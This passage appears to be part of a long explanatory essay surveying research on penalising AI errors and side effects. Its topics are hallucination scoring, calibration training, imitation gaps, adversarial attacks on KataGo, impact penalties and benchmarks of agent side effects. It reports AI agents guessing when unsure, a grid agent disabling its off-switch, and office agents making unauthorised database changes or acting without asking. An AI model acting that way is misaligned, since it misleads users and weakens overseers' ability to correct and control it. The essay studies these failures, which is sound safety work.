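A language model has a similar choice between answering a question and admitting that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues propose to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If its probability of being right is c, answering earns on average

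c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t) ÷ (1 − t).

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint lists the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A cautious model can be best under one penalty and a bold model under another, but one model can adapt to all of them if the question states the penalty.

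Exams for people have long used such penalties, but most AI benchmarks do not. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave so little that a wrong answer could score higher than abstaining.

Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

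Some current evaluations penalise wrong answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. That threshold is too low for uses in which an error does much more harm than an abstention. The firm Artificial Analysis also penalises wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and publishes a separate hallucination rate.

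That rate is easy to misread as a share of all questions. For GPT-5.5, the website Live in the Future lists an accuracy of 57 percent and a hallucination rate of 86 percent, which add up to more than 100 percent and so cannot both be shares of all questions. If the hallucination rate refers to the 43 percent of questions that the model did not get right, the model answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly, or 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. The website gives that ratio as about 1.5.

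### Where the threshold stops working

The scoring rule can only make a model act on its confidence. Suppose a model is 95 percent confident on some slice of questions but gets only 40 percent of them right. At t = 0.75, it expects to earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points per question, so it answers. It actually earns

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4.

Abstaining would have earned 0.

The model's confidence may even be accurate on average. Suppose this slice makes up one in twelve of the questions it answers with 95 percent confidence, and it gets all the others right. It is then right 95 percent of the time and averages 0.8 points per question, as its confidence implies. To make it abstain on this slice through the penalty alone, the developer would have to deduct more than 19 points for a wrong answer. The model would then abstain on the other eleven in every twelve questions too, just as the agent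 slowed down for every van.

In practice, models are overconfident even when the prompt states the penalty. The *Nature* study included the scoring rule in each SimpleQA question and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below the zero that a model would get by always abstaining.

The researchers also tried a simple check. The model answered each question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The results show why a developer might not adopt such a check if benchmarks measure only accuracy:

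| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, with check | Score at a stated penalty of 1, one answer | Score at a stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that included a penalty. However, it catches only errors that vary between attempts. A model with a blind spot tends to make the same mistake both times, so its two answers agree.

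### Training with the penalty

Stating a penalty in a question is different from training a model on it. In early attempts to train a single model to respond to different thresholds, the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to the training algorithm.

The algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of their spread. If six of eight answers are correct and two are wrong, each correct answer counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A larger penalty increases both the standard deviation and each answer's difference from the average by the same factor, so its size cancels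 out. The penalty's size affects the result only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues therefore left out the division. In the same example, a wrong answer now counts as −1.5 at a penalty of 1 and −7.5 at a penalty of 9. To keep the largest penalties from dominating training, they gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds. This doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, because it shrinks gains and losses by the same factor.

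They trained two open models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and factual questions. As the requested accuracy rose from 10 to 90 percent, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The model had learned to respond to the requested accuracy, but it fell short of the 90 percent target.

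The results for the larger model show where this kind of training helps. Overconfidence here means the average amount by which accuracy falls short of the requested level, and the score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with 0 for abstaining. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers:

| Test | Overconfidence, ordinary training | Overconfidence, penalised training | Score, ordinary training | Score, penalised training |
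|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.221 | 0.000 | −0.169 | 0.091 |
| AA-Omniscience | 0.265 | 0.209 | −0.198 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.372 | 0.368 | −0.309 | −0.132 |
| All eight tests, pooled | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.195 | 0.261 |

On the mathematics problems, the model learned to abstain from the ones it was likely to get wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, it became more cautious in general without learning which answers were wrong. It lost fewer points because it abstained more, but its remaining answers were hardly more accurate. Its overconfidence was 0.368, which is what a model would have if about 9 percent of its answers were right at every threshold. When it had to answer everything, it got 8.3 percent right.

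He and colleagues attribute the difference to missing knowledge. A model can often detect from its own working that a proof has gone badly, but it may have no such sign that a plausible name for an obscure prize-winner is wrong. The difference is obscured in the near-zero pooled figure because the larger tests, on which the model did well, count for more. When the eight tests are weighted equally, overconfidence falls only from 0.130 to 0.083.

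### Answers a model has no basis to know

Training can also teach guessing directly by showing a model correct answers that it has no way of knowing. Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model trained only on a large collection of text, before any question-and-answer training, must make up answers about arbitrary facts such as birthdays at a certain minimum rate if its probabilities match that text. The rate is roughly the share of those facts that occur only once in the text. If 20 percent of the birthdays occur only once, the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is the same as in the Good-Turing estimate.

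Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, often questions with correct answers. If an example gives the birthday of someone the model has never encountered, the model can memorise that date, but only the habit of answering with a specific date can carry over to other obscure people.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than ones that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. Stopping the training early avoids some of this increase, because the model learns the new facts last. The study covered only one model, Google's PaLM 2-M from 2023.

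Later work has looked at the mechanism, and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two findings. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model receives a question it cannot answer, its response imitates the answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. The first finding suggests a remedy in which the fine-tuning data gives "I don't know" as the answer to questions unfamiliar to the model. The developer has to test what the model knows first.

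A penalty for wrong birthdays has the same limit as the penalty for passing ambulances. Ruling out one date leaves 364 others, so the model learns almost nothing about the right one. It can learn to abstain if something in the question, such as an unfamiliar name, indicates that it is unlikely to know the answer.

### Copying an expert who sees more

A person who writes fine-tuning answers while consulting an encyclopaedia has information that the learner lacks. Agents that learn by imitating an expert face the same problem. In the driving example, an expert who can recognise ambulances slows down for the 1 percent of white vehicles that are ambulances and drives fast past the rest. To the agent, these decisions look random. If it copies them in the same proportion, it will slow down for a random 1 percent of white vehicles and drive fast past 99 percent of the ambulances. At a penalty of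 1,000, it would score an average of 0.02 points per vehicle, compared with 2 for always driving slowly and 9.92 for the expert.

Imitation makes matters worse than an ordinary penalty does because the penalty has no effect on what the agent learns. The expert avoids every penalty, so the demonstrations contain none, and the agent would behave the same way even if the penalty P were a million.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) defines the imitation gap as the difference between the teacher's behaviour and what the student learns. In its example, a reward lies behind one of several doors. The teacher knows which door and opens it at once, but the student learns only that the teacher opens doors, so it picks one at random. The paper proposes adjusting the balance between imitation and learning from rewards, so that the student can stop copying the teacher where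 the teacher relies on information hidden from the student.

An expert who already knows the answer also never shows how to find it, so, as *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out, the demonstrations contain no exploration. Our driving expert would never use the 0.5-point radio query, so an agent that learned only from the expert would never use it either, even though the agent needs it. The paper adds assumptions about how much exploring reduces reward, which let the agent work out when exploring is worthwhile.

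Sometimes the learner can recover the missing information from what has happened so far. An agent that cannot recognise an ambulance may notice that the cars behind it are pulling over. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a learner can eventually match the expert's average performance if its history reveals the hidden fact and it can recover from early mistakes. To do this, the learner has to practise the task itself while the expert supplies the right actions. Learners that only studied recordings of the expert struggled.

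*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives a bound for the case in which the expert sees everything relevant. Over a task of T steps, the learner's total loss compared with the expert is at most

T² × (2ε/√d + 2δ),

where ε is the error in copying the expert, d is the number of dimensions of an action, and δ measures how much of the expert's extra information the history fails to reveal. More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they leave δ unchanged. If the history reveals everything, δ is 0 and the second term disappears. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test, based on a diagram of causes and effects, for whether imitation is possible when the expert and the learner have different inputs.

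A system can therefore learn better from a less informed teacher. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) trained language-model agents with feedback from a teacher that had extra information about the task. The more of this information the teacher used, the better it performed, but the harder it was to imitate. The paper's compromise is a teacher that uses the extra information but stays close to what it would have done without that information. In the driving example, such a teacher might slow down for all vehicles with flashing lights, a behaviour the agent can copy.

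### Whether training closes a known gap

Unlike the learners in all of these cases, a Go program has full information, because both players see the whole board. Every loss counts as a penalty, and the strongest programs play far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that these programs misjudge cyclic groups, which are stones connected in a ring. An opponent program trained to exploit this won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move. It could still beat KataGo at ten million steps. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to do the same without a computer.

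*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat the opponent. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot does not exploit it. KataGo therefore rarely lost a training game because of the mistake, so it had little penalty to learn from.

After the discovery, KataGo's developer began to supply the missing penalty. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result along with two other defences:

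- **Studying known failures.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions that contained the problem. The retrained program never lost to the original opponent. But when the researchers trained that opponent further, it won 92 percent of its games, using only 8 percent as much computing power as the defence had. They also found an opponent that exploited an unrelated weakness.
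- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers alternately trained an opponent and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the opponents it had trained against. A new opponent, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, beat it 81 percent of the time.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. The new program played at a professional level and still misjudged cyclic groups.

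The defenders had all the information they needed, and in the first two cases they had many examples in which that information decided the game. They still seem to have learned particular arrangements of stones rather than the general idea of a ring. The variations that defeated them look minor to a person and are no harder to defend against.

Changing the network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, which offers too little variety. The defences had some effect. The final defender was harder to beat when it searched more deeply, and quadrupling its search to 1,024 steps slightly more than quadrupled the computing power needed to find a winning opponent.

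Evidence from other systems is thinner. The language models that He and colleagues trained did generalise in one respect, responding sensibly to thresholds of up to 95 percent although training had stopped at 90. But this was a small step along a scale they had already learned, whereas the Go programs had to recognise a new form of the same problem. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) is closer to the Go experiments. In that study, an adversary repeatedly revised its strategy against fixed strategies that language models had produced by eight methods, and all eight lost ground in the early rounds. The models were not retrained on their losses, so the study shows that an adapting opponent can find weaknesses, but not whether training would remove them.

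A developer who retrains a system on a known gap should therefore expect it to pass the old test. In the first Go defence, the original opponent's success rate fell to zero, but the weakness remained. A more informative test is to search the retrained system for failures again and compare the effort needed to find one before and after the repair.

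## Writing a penalty for harms outside the system's model

The penalties in the previous section all concerned harms the developer had already identified. No developer can list every harm in advance, and some become apparent only after release. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached homes in Asia.

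Even naming the harm may not be enough. Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a robot that pushes a box across a room and may dirty a rug on the way. A designer who thinks of this could write the reward as

−(seconds taken) − 10 × (new stains on the rug).

But if the robot represents only its own position and the box's, it has no value for "new stains" and cannot use the designer's penalty for them to choose a route.

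### What happens to whatever a reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it becomes harmful to optimise a reward that omits some of what people value. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. The robot's reward includes only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot increases this reward as far as it can.

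Their main theorem is that this eventually pushes human utility below any level u, however low, under two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for people. Formally, for every u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall low enough to do that much damage.

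When both conditions hold, it makes no difference which attributes the designer includes or how the robot optimises them. The first condition is also necessary for such a general guarantee. Suppose two attributes share 10 units of a resource, and utility is their sum. A robot that maximises one takes everything from the other, but the total stays at 10, so the omission does no harm. Omitting an attribute does harm when the trade-off gets worse the further the robot pushes it.

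The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward counts only revenue and engagement. If the system shifts resources evenly to those two, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at 0. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the reward worked.

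In this example, the total stops falling because negative values, once squared, also use up resources. The theorem instead assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others, so the total can keep falling for as long as the attribute can.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, any increase in a suitably written reward is a real gain. The other remedy is for people to keep updating the reward to cover whatever they currently care about most. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates and does not waste resources. If it might waste them, switching it off immediately is the only option guaranteed to avoid a loss. Both remedies depend on perceiving the omitted attributes, because the robot must hold them constant or a person must notice when they decline.

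### Penalising disturbance in general

A robot that moves boxes cannot keep everything constant. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that allow ordinary changes but discourage those that close off future possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the deviation between them, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette but will not break a vase to save a few steps.

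Their measure, relative reachability, is the average amount by which the agent has made states harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. If the quickest route takes N steps in a predictable world, R is γᴺ, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, R is simply 1 if the agent can reach y and 0 if it cannot. Then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

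where the sum runs over all |S| states y. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it incurs a larger penalty. A simpler measure, which considers only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, reaches its maximum with the first broken vase.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

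Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's total reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary goals need not include what the designer really wants. Spilled paint interferes with many possible tasks, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

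The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making desirable changes.

Both measures depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

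The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The comparison must also include later effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact. This baseline can still fail when inaction is dangerous. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, the agent driving it gets no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it too.

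### Results in small test worlds

Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five small grids, where an agent could move in four directions or stay still. In four of them, it had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase without putting it back on the belt. The agent received 1 point for completing its task. The researchers deducted 2 points for a side effect in their own scoring, but the agent never received that deduction. They used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned random values to the states. A tick means that the agent achieved the best possible outcome:

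| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Attainable utility, without planning ahead | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Attainable utility, planning nine steps ahead | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Five random goals were enough, which supports the idea that different goals depend on many of the same things. But the planning agents had perfect models of their grids, so the results do not cover harms missing from the model.

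In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline and compared it with the others in three grids, averaging over 20 runs. With that baseline, the agent behaved near-optimally under both relative reachability and attainable utility with the sushi, the vase and a box it had to push aside. The simpler measure failed with the box under every baseline. Pushing the box in any direction was irreversible, so the measure gave the maximum penalty whether or not the box ended up stuck in a corner.

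To set the weight β, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values in each grid and kept the one that scored best on a measure that counted the side effect. A developer who does not know the harm cannot choose the weight this way. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight, λ, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their grids, an agent with λ above 1 never finished a task by reaching the goal. Finishing ended the episode and reduced the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal to zero, so the penalty was λ and the total reward, 1 − λ, was negative.

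*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the agent is in use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The adjustment depends on someone or something recording those outcomes, so stained rugs that go unrecorded cannot raise λ.

### Why the dirty rug incurs no penalty

Suppose the robot and its box can be in any of 10 places around the rug, and the robot can always move between them. It can cross the rug and stain it or take a longer way round, and it has no means of cleaning. If its representation records whether the rug is clean, there are 20 states. All 20 are reachable while the rug is clean, but only 10 once it is stained. With γ = 1, relative reachability penalises the crossing by

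(20 − 10) ÷ 20 = 0.5.

If the representation records only positions, there are 10 states, all as reachable after the crossing as before. The penalty is 0.

Attainable utility gives the same result. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives 1 point for a clean rug, another gives 1 point for getting the box into a far corner, and there is no discounting. If the system does nothing, it can still achieve both. Crossing the rug reduces the attainable score on the first goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the second at 1, so the penalty is 1, or 0.5 after dividing by the total of 2. If both goals depend only on where the box is, crossing the rug changes neither score and the penalty is 0. Adding a thousand random goals would not help if they were all defined on positions.

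Saisubramanian and colleagues make this objection to penalties for disturbance in general. These methods assume that the agent's state representation is good enough to calculate the disturbance, but many agents represent only the features relevant to their task.

Turner and colleagues speculate that a few auxiliary goals related to the task could make an agent cautious even when it observes only part of the state. In their example, an agent first learns to clean, handle vases and operate machinery, then keeps what it has learned as auxiliary goals for a new job. This could help with the rug if a separate sensor had detected stains during the cleaning training. The robot might then have learned that crossing the rug lowers its cleaning reward, even though it never perceived a stain, but this knowledge would still have come from a system that could detect the dirt.

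An evaluator with access to the real state can define harm without relying on the robot's representation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) compares an agent's results with those in a world where it was not deployed, and extends the definition to agents that receive only partial observations. But a robot that cannot perceive stains still cannot make that comparison when it chooses a route.

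### Learning the penalty from feedback

One alternative is to let people supply the missing judgement. In a method that Saisubramanian and colleagues published in 2020, the agent receives feedback on its actions and learns a penalty for side effects from it. Its original task takes priority, but the developer sets a slack, δ, which is the amount of task reward the agent may give up. If V* is the best achievable task reward, the agent considers only policies that earn at least

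V* − δ,

and picks the one with the smallest expected side effects.

Suppose the robot needs 20 seconds to cross the rug and 26 to go round it. It goes round if the slack is at least 6 seconds, and otherwise has to cross. If the rug covers the only doorway, the robot crosses however large the slack is, because it is not allowed to abandon its task. This makes the method unsuitable for serious dangers, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, a robot could run over a sleeping person because stopping would exceed the slack.

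This works even if the robot cannot perceive the stain, as long as it can perceive the conditions that lead to one, such as being on the rug, and a person reports the result. If stains occur only when the wheels are muddy and the robot cannot detect mud, it will be penalised for some crossings and not for others that look the same to it. As with the ambulances and vans in the previous section, the robot has to treat both cases alike, and its caution depends on how it combines the conflicting reports.

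Feedback is also expensive and may be late or biased. AI judges are not yet an obvious substitute for people, since the best of the ten in *AgentHorizon* (2026) correctly labelled only 24.1 percent of bad side effects.

### Asking which features may change

An agent can also avoid harm by asking people what it may change. In a method that Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed in 2018, the agent's model includes which features of the world it could alter but not which of them people care about. The agent first looks for a way to do its task without changing any of the uncertain features. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks a person about a small number of features, chosen to limit how much worse its plan could be than the best permissible one, and then plans again using the answers.

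The robot might therefore ask whether it may dirty the rug, but only if there is no way around it. A later version of the method can detect when every possible plan would change something forbidden, and the agent then stops. Stopping is safer than finishing the task regardless, but unhelpful if people would accept a small stain to get their box.

The designer doesn't have to decide in advance which changes are harmful, but the method still needs a list of features that could change. A robot whose list contains only positions will ask whether it may move a chair, but not whether it may damage the rug.

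### Doubting the stated reward

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the designer's stated reward as evidence about the intended one. The agent uses Bayes' rule:

P(intended | stated) ∝ P(stated | intended) × P(intended).

The probability P(stated | intended) is high if the stated reward produces behaviour in the training environment that scores well on the intended reward.

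Suppose a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt paths, and the robot later encounters lava. Because lava never appeared in training, its value had no effect on the robot's behaviour during training, so the stated reward is no evidence of that value. If the robot initially considered −10, 0 and +10 equally likely values for crossing lava, it still does after seeing the stated reward. Their average is 0, so a robot that plans for the average would take a short cut across the lava, while one that plans for the worst plausible value would go round. The robot is protected by both recognising its uncertainty and planning cautiously.

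The robot has to detect that lava differs from grass and dirt. If its sensors register lava as dirt, it will apply what it learned about dirt. Krakovna and colleagues add that the method assumes the stated reward is correct for the training environment. If the training room contained a rug and the designer forgot to include stains in the reward, that reward would have led the robot to cross the rug, and the method would treat crossing it as fine. The method can therefore protect against a hazard the designer didn't foresee, such as lava, but not against one the designer overlooked in the training environment. Saisubramanian and colleagues also note that the calculations do not scale to large, complex settings.

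*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies similar caution to the agent's whole model of the world. The agent keeps many possible models and weights them by how well they fit its experience. It takes the most probable ones until their combined weight reaches a threshold, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. A higher threshold brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. Such an agent would avoid exploring and learn little by itself, so it can defer to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

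They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is also very likely never to cause an event that has not happened before, and the designer does not have to name the event. If nobody has ever driven over lava, some plausible model will predict that doing so leads to disaster, and the agent will plan for that model.

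The proof concerns an idealised agent and assumes that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. The mentor's behaviour also matters, because staining a rug is not a new event if the mentor has already pushed boxes over rugs. And if a stain leaves no trace in the agent's observations or rewards, the agent cannot distinguish a crossing that causes the first stain from one that causes none, so it has no reason to be pessimistic.

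### Changing the environment instead of the robot

Sometimes the simplest solution is for a person to make simple changes to the environment so that the robot does less harm. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed this approach, called environment shaping, in 2021. The robot keeps optimising its task without any information about side effects. Rolling up or covering a rug, for example, would protect it even from a robot that can never learn what a stain is.

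The method works only if the person recognises the harm and can change the surroundings. Someone can move a rug at home but cannot remove puddles from public roads. The changes also have to suit the robot's usual behaviour. If a software update changes its route, it may dirty a different rug, so the method is a poor choice for systems that change often.

### Comparing what each method has to perceive

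Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties: how severe they are, whether they can be reversed, whether they can be avoided, how often they occur, whether they are certain or only probable, how far the agent can observe them, and whether they prevent it from completing its task. A stained rug is a mild side effect, perhaps permanent and usually avoidable, that does not stop the robot from delivering the box. The stain is easy to miss because the robot appears to have succeeded.

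Observability matters most here. The survey's table covers ten methods. Five require observable side effects, and the other five are listed as indifferent to observability. None was designed specifically for effects that the agent can observe only partly or not at all. The second column below gives the survey's entries, and the third applies each method to the rug:

| Method | Side effects it covers, according to the survey | What the rug example requires | Main limitation |
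|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Observable | The robot's state includes stains | Too much computation beyond small grids |
| Attainable utility preservation | Any | The robot's state or auxiliary goals register stains | Also discourages useful changes |
| Learned penalty with slack | Any | The robot perceives the rug, and a person reports stains | Unsuitable for serious dangers |
| Feature queries | Observable | Stains are on the robot's list of features | Cannot ask about an unlisted feature |
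| Inverse reward design | Any | The robot recognises the rug as something new | Assumes the reward was right in training |
| Pessimism with a mentor | Not included | Stains affect what the robot observes or its rewards, and the mentor avoids them | An idealised agent |
| Environment shaping | Any | A person notices stains and can move the rug | Needs changeable surroundings and a stable robot |

The survey lists "any" for attainable utility, which is too generous. Its own text includes the method among those that need an adequate state representation, and the rug calculation leads to the same conclusion. "Any" is similarly misleading for inverse reward design, which gives no protection when a robot cannot distinguish lava from dirt.

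### Hidden side effects in office software

The survey, written before language models could work as agents, listed side effects under partial observability as an open problem. Companies now give language-model agents access to databases in which one change can trigger others automatically. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this built on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and other internal work. The test's version of ServiceNow has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows.

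In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. Both assignments appear allowed to the agent because the employee's security clearance is high enough for each item. But the first assignment gives the employee more than three items, so a workflow lowers their clearance, and they no longer qualify for the second item. The software reports only that the assignments succeeded.

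The researchers gave four models 50 tasks with constraints of this kind, averaging 13 steps. In one condition, the agents received only the software's normal responses. In the other, they also received an audit log of every change to the database, including changes that the workflows had made:

| Model | Completed, normal responses | Completed without a violation | Completed, with audit log | Completed without a violation, with audit log |
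|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Most of the apparent successes without the log involved a violation. Every model did better with the log, but none completed as many as a third of the tasks without a violation. The log records each change only after it has happened and does not include the rule behind it, so an agent may learn of the harm too late to avoid it. Using the log also raised Sonnet's average cost per task from $1.79 to $3.60, and many companies would not give an agent such broad access.

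In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had newer models work out the hidden rules instead. After a practice run, one model looks for changes that the software's responses do not explain and proposes rules that might have caused them. Another tests each proposal in a fresh copy of the environment. For example, incomplete feedback suggested that the software automatically raised the recorded cost of items above $10,000. The agent tried cheaper items, found that their costs changed too, and corrected the rule. Confirmed rules go into a ledger that the agent consults in later tasks. A separate program checks every action against company policy before the agent can carry it out.

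On 20 test tasks, the full method raised the share that GLM-5.3-Flash completed without a violation from 35 to 75 percent. The learned rules contributed more to this gain than the program that checked actions against policy. Removing the rules from the finished system lowered its score from 75 to 40 percent, while removing the policy check lowered it only to 70. The initial system with the policy check but no learned rules scored 30 percent, because even a correct check is little use if it relies on an outdated picture of the database. With three other models, the full method raised safe completion from 20–35 percent to 65–80 percent.

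Of the 54 rules that the four models learned, 49 were fully correct when the researchers compared them with the real workflows. The other five described the right mechanism but left out some of the conditions under which it applied.

The gains are large, but the test was small enough that one task is worth 5 percentage points. The test tasks were also variations on the 10 types used for practice, so many of the same hidden rules probably applied. The method needs a copy of the environment in which mistakes do no damage, and feedback from an evaluator that can recognise violations. It also depends on hidden effects showing up eventually, as a lowered clearance does when the agent looks up the employee again. A stain would never show up in a record of box positions.

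### Listing what is allowed

A designer who cannot list every harm may be able to list the changes that a task permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this approach to evaluate agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. Each of its 201 tasks comes with a set of authorised changes. A program extracts every change the agent made and counts as collateral damage

changes made − (changes the user authorised + routine bookkeeping).

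For example, if a user asks the system to reply to a customer and it also comments on a linked internal ticket, that comment counts as collateral damage even if the reply is perfect.

Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs with 11 models, ranging from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that met the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 percent. That figure overstates how often agents do a job properly but also make an unauthorised change, because 45 of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and had no goal to meet until the agent asked a question. On the other 156 tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1 percent.

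These agents had the relevant records, so missing information explains little of the damage. They also had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they made a change without asking in 38.8 percent of the ambiguous runs. For example, an agent forwarded one of two emails that both fitted the description.

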